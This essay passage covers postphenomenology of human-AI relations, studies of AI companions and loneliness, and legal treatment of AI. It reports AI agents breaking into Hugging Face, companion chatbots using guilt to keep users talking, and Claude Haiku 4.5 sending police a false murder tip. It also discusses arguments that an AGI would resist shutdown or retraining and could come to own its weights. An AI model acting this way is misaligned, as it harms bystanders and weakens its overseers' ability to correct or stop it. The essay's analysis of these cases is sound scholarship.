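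Limited capability is also a safeguard, and the companies are working to remove it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, although it found the company's evidence inadequate. By November, METR still considered the risk from the models of mid-July low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better AI will also improve the methods of control. That would be enough only if the controls improved at least as fast as the models, and Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether an AI would try to escape its controls.

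## How people relate to AI, and what that does to the idea of a machine

An AI system can change how people live with machines without having power or hidden aims. If millions of people confide in a chatbot, the break in how humans relate to technology may already have happened, even if the chatbot is harmless and its developer fully controls it. Judging whether this is new requires an account of how people related to machines before. The best-known account is in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), by the American philosopher Don Ihde.

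### Ihde's four relations

Ihde started from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. One of its central ideas is intentionality, which here means directedness rather than purpose. When people see or hear, they always see or hear something. Ihde asked what part a device plays when a person attends to something, and found four possibilities. Verbeek (2008) gives each a schema in *Cyborg intentionality*. The arrow points to what the person attends to, and the parentheses mark what the person experiences as a unit or leaves in the background.

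| Relation | Schema | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Someone looks through a pair of glasses and stops noticing them |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Someone reads a thermometer to find out how cold it is |
| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | Someone deals with a cash machine as if it were a bank teller |
| Background | human (– technology – world) | The heating keeps a room warm while nobody thinks about it |

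"Hermeneutic" means relating to interpretation. A thermometer gives a number that a person has to know how to read, rather than making them feel the cold. "Alterity" means otherness. Ihde called a device in an alterity relation a quasi-other because it seems to act independently and to respond, but is not a genuine other as a person is.

The relations describe ways of using a device, not the device itself. Ihde called this multistability. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, gives the examples of the typewriter and the telephone, which inventors first developed as aids for blind people and people with poor hearing. It would therefore be a mistake to assign AI to a single relation.

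### Verbeek's extensions

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, thought Ihde's list covered devices people use, but not devices that merge with people's bodies or surroundings. He added a cyborg relation, later called fusion, for pacemakers and brain implants. Its schema is (human/technology) → world, where the slash means that nobody can separate the person's share of the experience from the device's.

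FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation* describes two more relations, immersion and augmentation. In immersion (human ↔ technology/world), the surroundings also respond to the person. A hospital bed may detect that a patient has fallen out, and designers have built a mirror for waiting rooms that shows patients how they will look in five years if they keep smoking. Augmentation combines two of Ihde's relations. Someone wearing smart glasses sees the street through them and also reads information on their screen.

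In Verbeek's composite relation, human → (technology → world), the second arrow represents the device's own way of picking out aspects of the world. A sound recorder, for example, captures the background noise that a listener ignores. Verbeek calls this technological intentionality, and it doesn't require the device to have a mind. A language model has it too, since its training determines which patterns in a text affect its answer.

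### A chatbot, a coding agent and a companion

A user can have several of these relations with a chatbot in one conversation. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects reads the answer as information about the world, which is a hermeneutic relation. Unlike a working thermometer, whose reading depends on the temperature, a chatbot can give a fluent answer that is false. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) therefore treats the need to check AI's output as central to this relation. If the user starts to argue with the chatbot, the relation becomes one of alterity. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) argues that each such exchange determines what the computer is at that moment, for example a calculator or a collaborator.

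Embodiment fits AI least well. Waern, in *Vår teknikrelation med AI* ("Our technological relation to AI"), argues that people treat a computer as a tool because its designers maintain an illusion of complete control. Designers can't maintain that illusion for systems that learn from data, because nobody fully understands why such a system reaches a particular conclusion.

A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug treats the agent much like a colleague, then reads the changed code to see what it did. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* suggests that automatic checkers may eventually do this reading, and that AI would then recede into the background like the heating. This possibility exposes a limit of Ihde's scheme, which describes what people notice. A system that people no longer notice may have more freedom to act than one they argue with. An agent that manages a company's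 servers overnight would be in a background relation to the staff, but also a good candidate for the practical break.

Companion apps are the clearest case of alterity. Replika, for instance, gives each user a chatbot that has a name and a face and remembers details from earlier conversations. The user attends to the chatbot itself rather than using it to perceive something else.

### Proposals for a new relation

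Some philosophers think "quasi-other" is too weak a description of such systems. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection “Postphenomenology in the Age of AI”*, writes that AI puts the classical notion of alterity "under pressure". Kanemitsu (2019), in *The robot as other*, had already proposed calling some robots "another-others". In his scheme, a car is a quasi-other because it seems independent and interacts with its driver. Another-others also influence people, which for him means transforming what people do in ways that nobody necessarily expected. A fuel gauge that prompts a driver to refuel doesn't influence the driver in this sense, because that is the gauge's intended purpose.

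Kanemitsu's examples do not support the distinction well. Kaspar is a child-sized robot that speaks pre-programmed words to help autistic children practise social skills, and PARO is a robot seal that calms people with dementia. Carers use both because they expect these effects. A companion app whose user gradually stops seeing friends would fit the definition better. Even then, the relation may be new only for machines, since people have long lived with animals that don't always do what they want. Kanemitsu quotes Verbeek's remark that a car is far less of an other than a horse, which may disobey its rider or be frightened by a rabbit.

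In *Vibe-Creation*, Levin (2026) argues that none of Ihde's four relations describes creative work with AI, because people work out what they want as they go, rather than giving the AI a finished intention to carry out. The model's replies change what they want, and their new requests change what the model produces. Levin calls the temporary combination of person and model a "Third Entity". In Levin's example, Michelangelo would dictate a design for a robot sculptor to carve, but with generative AI he would suggest qualities such as heroic anticipation, look at the result and perhaps ask for vulnerability as well.

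But Levin describes the real Michelangelo as negotiating with the marble at every stroke of the chisel, so a sculptor's intention could already change during the work. Postphenomenologists also hold that every technology helps to shape the people who use it. Generative AI does this faster and, unlike marble, responds to what a person says. That is a large difference of degree, and Ihde's categories can accommodate it if different parts of a conversation can fall under different categories.

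### A car, a phone menu and ELIZA

Some owners talk to their cars, encourage them on steep hills and apologise for scratches. Waern argues that a thing doesn't have to be intelligent for people to treat it as a creature, as long as it does something they don't fully control. She mentions sea captains who call their boat "she" and say she can be moody in a choppy sea. The companion differs from these older machines because it replies, whereas a car's owner has to supply both sides of the conversation.

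An automated phone menu speaks and responds to what the caller says or presses, yet hardly anybody becomes fond of one. Ihde came across a robot in a Japanese department store that told customers where to find things. He suspected that it was only an amusing way of directing them to something else, which made the relation hermeneutic again. A phone menu works the same way, because the caller wants the billing department, not the menu. Speech is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to become an other.

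ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966, could converse and appeared to pay attention. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and matched the sentence against a template for that keyword. It then swapped the pronouns and inserted part of the sentence into a stock reply. If a user wrote that the program hated them, it could reply with a question about why they thought so. It also stored some remarks containing the word "my" to return to when it found no keyword.

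Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had no representation of what words meant. But he recalled in 1976 that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She must have known it was a program, so her wish for privacy did not depend on mistaking it for a person. This case fits the description in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) of agency as something that arises in the encounter, and is neither fixed in the system nor merely projected by the user.

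People were confiding in ELIZA, a very simple computer program, by 1966, almost sixty years before the present debate. If treating a machine as a person is enough for a break in how humans relate to technology, the break had already happened by then. But ELIZA only rephrased what users typed, so nobody could sensibly have asked it whether to leave a job or a marriage. A language model can answer such questions, refer to what the user said months ago, and change the user's mind. People asking AI for advice is therefore better evidence of a new relation than their affection for it.

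### Companionship, advice and loneliness

Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their use of AI and their friendships. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33 percent had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and about 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the remaining 7 percent had all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of those who had, so at least about four in five of the young people who had tried AI companionship also had a strong friendship in person.

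Figures on the use of AI companions can include people who tried one only once, and they depend on what respondents count as a companion. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. It found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly, but only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Many of the others may have been curious or wanted entertainment.

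Gallup also found that people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI, or AI may make people lonelier, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two. The same problem affects *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI. People with fewer close relationships were more likely to use it for companionship. Those who did tended to have lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily and revealed a lot about themselves.

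Experiments can provide better evidence about causes. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. But the relief may not last. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and analysed more than 300,000 messages. Participants were randomly assigned to a text or voice version of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. In all groups, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

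However, the researchers did not assign how long participants spent with the chatbot, so unhappy participants may just have talked more. And because every participant used the chatbot, the experiment can't show how they would have fared without it. On present evidence, a conversation can relieve loneliness for a while and heavy use is a warning sign, but nobody has established that heavy use causes the harm.

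Strong attachment seems to be rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate relies on the company's own classification of conversations, and ChatGPT is not primarily a companion app. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, even this small share would be 1.2 million people. For most users, AI adds to human relationships without replacing them. The large change so far is that asking a machine for advice has become normal, at least among the young.

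### Rees's argument

People's habits can change while their concepts stay the same. Someone may ask a chatbot for advice every day and still think of it as a machine in the old sense. Tobias Rees argues that the old sense no longer works. His argument, which he makes in *Non-Human Words* and in an interview with Noema, has four premises.

1. Since the seventeenth century, Europeans have defined the human by contrast with animals and machines, and language has marked the boundary.
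2. This way of defining the human is an invention of that period and not a timeless truth.
3. Language models have language, which they learned from examples, although they are neither human nor alive.
4. Something that has language but is not human fits on neither side of the boundary.

Rees concludes that the boundary has failed, along with the concepts built on it.

For the first premise, Rees relies on René Descartes, who wrote in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that parrots can pronounce words but cannot show that they think what they are saying. Descartes also allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but he denied that it could arrange words to respond to the meaning of whatever people said in its presence. A phone menu fails this test, and so did ELIZA once a conversation left its script. Today's language models arguably pass it, which is a striking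 point in Rees's favour, since one of the founders of the distinction thought no machine ever would.

Not all Europeans accepted the distinction, though. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *Man a Machine* in 1747, and many scientists since have regarded humans as complicated mechanisms. For them, a talking machine is a major engineering achievement that doesn't upset their concepts. Rees's first premise therefore holds for an influential tradition, but not for everyone within it.

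The second premise rests on a history of ideas about language. According to Rees, ancient and medieval thinkers believed that humans had received a spark of the divine reason that ordered the world, so studying language was a way to study reality. Around 1600, people began to see language as a human tool for naming and controlling things. Only later did they come to see it as how individuals give meaning to their world.

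Rees uses this history against the linguist Emily Bender, who distinguishes the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which relates the form to something outside language. Bender argues that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Rees replies that this objection assumes the modern idea that only humans make meaning. But an idea can be recent and still correct, as the germ theory of disease is. A better reply is that developers now also train models on images and on the results of running their code, so the models no longer learn from form alone. This weakens Bender's original argument, though whether it gives a model meaning in her sense is still open.

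The fourth premise is the easiest to resist. A follower of Descartes can say that language was only ever a sign of reason, and that engineers have now produced the sign without the reason. Rees considers such replies nostalgic and compares them to pelicans insisting that only pelicans really fly. The comparison assumes what he needs to prove, because anyone can see that other birds fly, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether it understands at all. Rees does establish that talking sensibly no longer settles the matter, and that people who want to keep the boundary must draw it somewhere else.

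### Tools with no tasks of their own

In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson draw the line at having tasks of one's own. They argue that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus. A map doesn't know the way home, because it has no home to get to. The people who make and use maps have the knowledge and the destinations. Likewise, a language model has no tasks, and only its user has something to find out or get done. If they are right, Rees's third premise is false in the sense he needs, because producing suitable words is not the same as speaking.

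The comparison with maps is less natural for AI agents, because they choose their own steps. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face presumably did so without any user asking them to. Goddu, Noë and Thompson could answer that the agents still had nothing at stake. They could say that people have tasks of their own because they have needs and things go well or badly for them, and that no amount of skill would give an AI needs or a stake in how things go. Rees partly agrees. He thinks AI lacks the need to live a life, and that however smart it becomes, "it cannot be smart for me".

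This is a coherent way to keep the word "tool", but it makes the word less reassuring. A machine with no needs or tasks of its own can still pursue a course that nobody chose, as the boat did when it went in circles in OpenAI's racing game. The argument therefore counts against a conceptual break but does not affect the case for a practical one.

### Mazlish's fourth discontinuity

The historian Bruce Mazlish came to almost the opposite conclusion from Rees in his 1967 essay *The Fourth Discontinuity*, which he expanded into a book in 1993. He began with Sigmund Freud's remark that science had wounded human pride three times. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans are animals, and Freud believed he had shown that people are not masters of their own minds. Each removed a gap that people had imagined between themselves and the rest of nature.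 Mazlish thought one gap remained, between humans and machines, and that it too was an illusion.

He had two main reasons. First, humans evolved together with their tools, so there was never a purely natural human to whom technology was added later. Second, the concepts that explain how a computer works also help to explain the brain. On this view, AI makes people notice a continuity they had preferred to ignore, rather than creating a break.

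Some postphenomenologists defend a similar view. Verbeek cites the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that technology invented humanity, not the reverse. Without writing, for example, people would interpret the world quite differently. In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, Pavanini (2024) argues that AI that seems to replicate human thought can make people feel diminished only if they assume technology played no part in making them what they are.

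Mazlish's argument has weaknesses. Three illusory gaps don't prove that a fourth is illusory, and two things can share principles without being the same. Rees himself points out that birds, planes and drones all obey the laws of aerodynamics, and that nobody concludes they are the same. Humans may well have evolved with tools and still differ from them in every way that matters morally.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to. Mazlish makes a claim about humans and machines, while Rees makes one about the concepts people use for them. The Earth was already moving when Copernicus proposed that it does, but his proposal meant astronomers had to give up much of what they believed. AI could likewise cause a break in how people think by revealing a continuity in nature that was already there. Mazlish and Rees disagree mainly about what should replace the old picture. Mazlish would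 place humans and machines on one continuous line, whereas Rees thinks AI falls between the old categories, in a territory people do not yet have words for.

### New moral problems and new instances of old ones

Neither view shows whether AI raises new moral problems. Philosophers had discussed the same question about computers in what they called the uniqueness debate. Walter Maner, who introduced the term "computer ethics" in the 1970s, argued in 1996 that some moral problems would not exist without computers and have no satisfactory analogy elsewhere. One of his examples was a 1985 failure at the Bank of New York, where a software counter exceeded the largest number it could store. The bank had to borrow more than $20 billion overnight and paid about $5 million in interest. Maner thought no older device could fail this way.

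Deborah Johnson, in her textbook *Computer Ethics*, took a middle position. She described the moral problems that computers raise as new species of a familiar genus. Copying software is a new way to take what belongs to someone else, and a database is a new way to invade privacy. Each problem has distinctive features that affect the right answer, but it is still a problem of property or privacy, which people already know.

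In 2002, Herman Tavani identified the mistake behind much of this debate, which is to assume that because computers have unique features, the moral problems they raise must also be unique. The bank's failure, for example, had an unusual cause but raised the familiar moral question of how much care a firm owes to those who depend on it. Tavani added that a field of study can be worth having even if none of its problems is unique.

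His point applies to AI companions. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic conversation from the app, and many users grieved as though a partner had rejected them. No firm had ever been able to change the personality of thousands of people's confidants with one update, but the moral problem was a familiar kind. The company had encouraged people to depend on it and then changed the terms without their consent, as a care home might when it replaces all of its staff.

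Whether anyone could wrong the AI itself is a stronger candidate for a new kind of problem. This question continues older disputes over whether animals, for example, count morally, but people have never before had to ask it about something they manufactured and sold. Even if AI is a conceptual break, then, it does not necessarily leave people without moral guidance. They can start from the nearest older problem and check whether AI differs in ways that make the usual answer unsuitable.

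### Wellner's advice to regulators

In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation* (2024), Galit Wellner observes that the arrow in Ihde's formulas for human-technology relations starts from the human, whereas many AI systems are directed at the human. They select what people see, infer their mood or steer what they say. She therefore reverses the arrow, and replaces "technology" with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset", because an AI system deals with the world through data about it.

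| Wellner's relation | Schema | Example | What she draws from it for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bodily relations (from embodiment) | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | Face recognition at a border | Treat identification at a protest differently from identification in a shop |
| Maximum opacity (from hermeneutic) | I ← (algorithm – dataset) | A tool that screens job applicants | Have developers explain the system's logic while protecting trade secrets |
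| "Her" (from alterity) | I ← algorithm (– dataset) | A chatbot that steers a customer towards a purchase | Disclose the context and purpose of the conversation |
| Background collection (from background) | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | Political advertisements aimed at individual voters | Let everyone see the advertisements and respond to them |

Wellner calls the user's resulting position "relegation", a delegation that the user has not chosen. Her example is investment banks that infer brokers' moods from their typing speed and use the result to restrain their trading when markets swing. She wants regulators to reveal relegation where it happens, give people ways to regain control, and compensate them for financial losses or harm to their rights.

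She organises rules this way because she thinks relations change more slowly than products. The EU, for example, had to add its chapter on general-purpose models late because the draft AI Act listed particular applications. If somebody invented a way to identify people from a distance by their genes, a rule about the body as a source of data would already cover it. This is a sensible way to keep rules from going out of date, although a rule that broad would leave courts and agencies to decide what it means in each case.

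Wellner overstates one point when she says users cannot resist relegation. In her own example, WhatsApp in Hebrew kept suggesting the male form of words to women, who rejected the suggestion each time. They could resist, but only with effort that male users did not have to make. For regulators, how much effort resistance takes is a more useful measure than whether it is possible.

Her advice on chatbots goes further than most current law. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also requires reminders at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Such notices prevent deception, but Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program. Waern adds that notices about background technology tend to fail because they interrupt people, who click them away as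 they do cookie warnings. She suggests giving people control afterwards, such as the power to order a system to forget them.

Disclosing the purpose of a conversation, as Wellner proposes, would tell users something they may not know. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In about two out of five, the chatbot used tactics such as guilt, or hints that the user would miss something, to keep the user talking. Users can know that a companion is a machine without realising that it is using these tactics to keep them from leaving. A regulator could require the company to disclose the tactics or ban them as an unfair commercial practice.

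A regulator could enforce either rule in the usual way. The reversed arrow begins with a company that trains the system and profits from its use, and a court can fine that company. Wellner's map is less helpful where AI harms people who have no relation to it. Hugging Face was not a user of the agents that broke into its systems, and no disclosure to the agents' users would have protected it.

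## Whether law should treat AI as a product, an agent or a person

When an AI system harms a bystander, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, the law's classification of the system determines whom the bystander can sue. The law already has rules for things, for agents (people who act on someone else's behalf) and for persons that are not human, such as companies. It could therefore regulate AI even if AI were a real break with earlier technology. Legal scholars have argued for each classification.

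| How the law would treat AI | What this assumes | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| As a product | Companies control the risk through design | Those who build, adapt or sell it, if it is defective |
| As an agent without intentions | It acts for someone but has no state of mind a court could examine | The person or company it acts for |
| As a holder of limited rights | It has goals of its own and responds to incentives | Possibly the AI itself, out of property it owns |

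### AI as a product

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A single item may differ from the intended design, the design itself may be unsafe, or the warnings may be inadequate. Courts commonly judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

Treating AI as a product makes sense if the companies that train, adapt and sell a system can control its risks better than anyone else, if having to pay for harm makes them more careful, and if a court can say what a safer design would have been.

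The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) apply this approach to defamation in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents several. They argue that a court should compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the model does not research a topic before it writes. Different companies may train the base model, adapt it and offer it to the public, and each would owe a duty suited to its part. Those duties include choosing training material carefully, filtering harmful output and testing for risks. A warning label would not excuse careless design.

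A Georgia court was more lenient in a lawsuit that Ayres and Balkin mention. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated an answer for a journalist that falsely said Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about such errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. The same year, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI over her son's death, as long as the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

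The third condition is the hardest to meet when AI does something nobody foresaw. An engineer can check a car's failed brakes against the design, but a language model has no comparable design for its behaviour, and often nobody can say which change in its training would have prevented a particular act. A court could call every harmful act a defect, but the developer would then be insuring the public against any harm the model causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. But a company is generally not liable if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

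A court can avoid part of the problem by examining the whole system instead of just the model. A safer design might use the same model but add stricter limits on which websites it can reach, or a monitor that stops suspicious actions. An expert can testify that such a safeguard would have prevented the harm without explaining why the model acted as it did. This approach is less useful for models with published weights, which anyone can run without the safeguards.

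### AI as an agent without intentions

Much of the law depends on what somebody meant or knew. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker either knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If software has no knowledge or intentions, a company could escape such rules by replacing its staff with software. Ayres and Balkin propose a way to prevent this.

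1. Current AI systems do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
2. Courts already have methods for actors whose minds they cannot read. They presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts, or they ask what a reasonable person would have done.
3. The best reason to require proof of an actual state of mind is to protect human freedom, such as the freedom to speak without fear of lawsuits. AI has no such freedom to protect.
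4. People or companies decide to build and use each AI system.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin conclude that courts should judge an AI system's conduct by objective standards and hold the people behind it responsible. Using an AI agent instead of a human one should generally not reduce the care a person owes to others. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

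The proposal combines two rules that can lead to different verdicts. An employer must pay when an employee carelessly hurts someone at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. An employer must also pay for its own carelessness in training or supervision. Applied to AI, the first rule is much stricter, because a victim has to prove only that the AI behaved worse than it should have. Courts would need a standard for how AI should behave. A competent person doing the same job is an obvious choice, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them and harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, a million agents checking a small website for updates could shut it down, though one person doing so causes no trouble.

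The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan writes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible. Someone might start an agent anonymously on rented servers and then abandon it. A court could look to the company that released the underlying model, but that company may have had no dealings with the user and no way to stop the agent.

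Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law does not need to make AI a legal person. They separate an AI system's legal status from attribution (whose conduct its acts count as) and from governance. A court could treat an AI's act as intentional for the purpose of one legal rule, and hold a company responsible for it, without deciding that the AI has rights or moral standing. In their view, this achieves the practical aims of personhood proposals.

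### AI agents that refuse to break the law

Making principals pay does little to deter those who want a crime committed and expect to get away with it. A human employee might refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, but an AI agent has no such fear. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that developers build agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal, saying that an agent should refuse to act illegally even when doing so would serve the person it works for. The idea comes from agency law, which has always assumed that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, a principal could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them.

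The argument assumes that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and that punishing people afterwards will not prevent enough of the harm. Both assumptions are reasonable. It also requires developers to make agents recognise illegal acts and refuse them reliably, which is an unsolved part of the alignment problem. A developer that can't get a model to follow a list of instructions is unlikely to get it to follow the criminal code, which is longer and less clear.

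Many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that such concepts do not apply straightforwardly to AI. For example, taking someone's umbrella is theft if the taker knows it belongs to someone else, but not if they honestly think it is their own. Developers could use Ayres and Balkin's method and train an agent to act as if it intended every foreseeable result. The agent would then refuse some lawful requests, which may be acceptable where mistakes are dangerous.

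### AI as a holder of limited rights

The proposals above all leave AI without rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this will become dangerous once companies build AGI, meaning autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They would give such systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. They propose this to protect humans, and do not assume that AI is conscious or can suffer. In Lawfare, they acknowledge that the proposal may sound radical.

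The argument assumes that AGI will have goals that partly conflict with human ones and will be able to plan and act in the world. Under present law, it would be its developer's property. If its goals overlapped with the developer's by 40 percent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it. Either would prevent the AGI from achieving its goals, so it would have a reason to resist. That would give humans more reason to shut it down quickly, which would give the AGI more reason to act first.

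Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

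If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A right not to be switched off would only move value from humans to the AI. If it raised the AI's payoff from peace to 4.5 and lowered the humans' to 1.5, humans would be more tempted to attack. The AI would also have no reason to expect humans to keep honouring the right as AI became more capable.

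Trade differs because both sides gain. People could offer computing power, for instance, in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts could not enforce a contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other, because after a breach the victim could not sue. But they could enforce billions of small bargains, and a side that attacked would lose all future ones. Suppose trade adds *v* to each side's payoff from mutual peace in the table. If one side thinks the other will stay peaceful with probability *q*, peace gives it *q* × (3 + *v*) on average, and attacking gives it 4*q* + (1 − *q*). Peace is better when *q* is greater than 1/*v*. If *v* is 2, each side must think the other more likely than not to stay peaceful, but if *v* is 10, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough. Trade therefore makes peace easier to sustain, though two sides that distrust each other enough will still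 fight.

The value of trade also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that they may have something to sell for longer than people expect. Even if AI becomes better than humans at every task, it may gain by focusing on its most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage. But comparative advantage shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them. A very powerful AI could also take their land and electricity, which might be worth more to it than anything they could sell. The argument is strongest for AI that could do serious damage but couldn't be sure of winning a conflict, and weakest for the superintelligence that people fear most.

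*Against Coercion* (2026) considers the worry that an AI might keep such a bargain only at first. One of its answers is that AI systems would also need the legal order to protect them from each other. This is plausible if many systems have similar power, but they could instead protect themselves through an agreement that excludes humans, as the two misaligned systems do in *AI 2027*.

*Against Coercion* also goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that an AI own its weights and the computing resources it needs, and that nobody be able to take them away. A developer might then be unable to switch the AI off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could prevent this by balancing the AI's rights against human ones, as they do when human rights conflict. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline for a while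 without permanent harm. This is a good defence of pausing an AI but a weaker defence of deleting or retraining it, which Salib and Goldstein argue an AI has reason to resist.

Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have the rights they propose for AI. Corporations also have goals that differ from the public's, and the law controls them partly through their contracts and property. Rajagopalan objects that every earlier nonhuman legal person acted through human officeholders. A company has directors and a Hindu idol has managers, whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. An AI with rights might have nobody in that position, so the corporate precedent is a stronger argument for letting an AI own property than for relying on it to obey a judgment.

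### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on the police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip included the words "I may have information regarding this case" and a claim to remember someone who matched the description. The page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

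The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. On 28 September, 72 days later, Anthropic discovered what had happened. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic told them on 7 October, but a note in the company's own account gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They found no sign of a breach but objected that an AI had posed as someone with knowledge of a killing.

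On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this case and several others and describes their effect on the world as minimal. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

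Product law fits the case badly, even though Anthropic both built and used the model and is clearly the company to sue. Strict product liability applies to products that are sold or distributed, and this was an internal test. It also mainly compensates for injury and property damage, and the tip caused neither. The city could instead claim that Anthropic ran the test carelessly. It would need to show only that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, not that anyone foresaw a false murder tip. That seems easy, because a program that performs tasks on random web pages will sooner or later find a form it can submit. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from sending anything. But the city could claim little beyond some staff time, and American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services.

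If the model counts as an agent, Anthropic is its principal and answers for the tip much as it would if an employee had sent it during a test. The company could hardly say that the model had ignored its instructions, since they left room for what it did. A criminal charge would be harder to prove. In Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none, and it is unclear whether Claude knew anything in that sense. Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether the people who designed and ran the system had acted reasonably. That test is fair when the penalty is compensation but harsher when it is a criminal conviction, because it would punish carelessness as if it were a lie.

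A model built on O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal should not have sent the tip. One advantage of their approach is that a general duty to obey the law might have covered what Anthropic's list of prohibitions missed. But the model would also have had to recognise that the police form was real, and if Anthropic's explanation is right, the model that sent the tip may have failed to recognise this.

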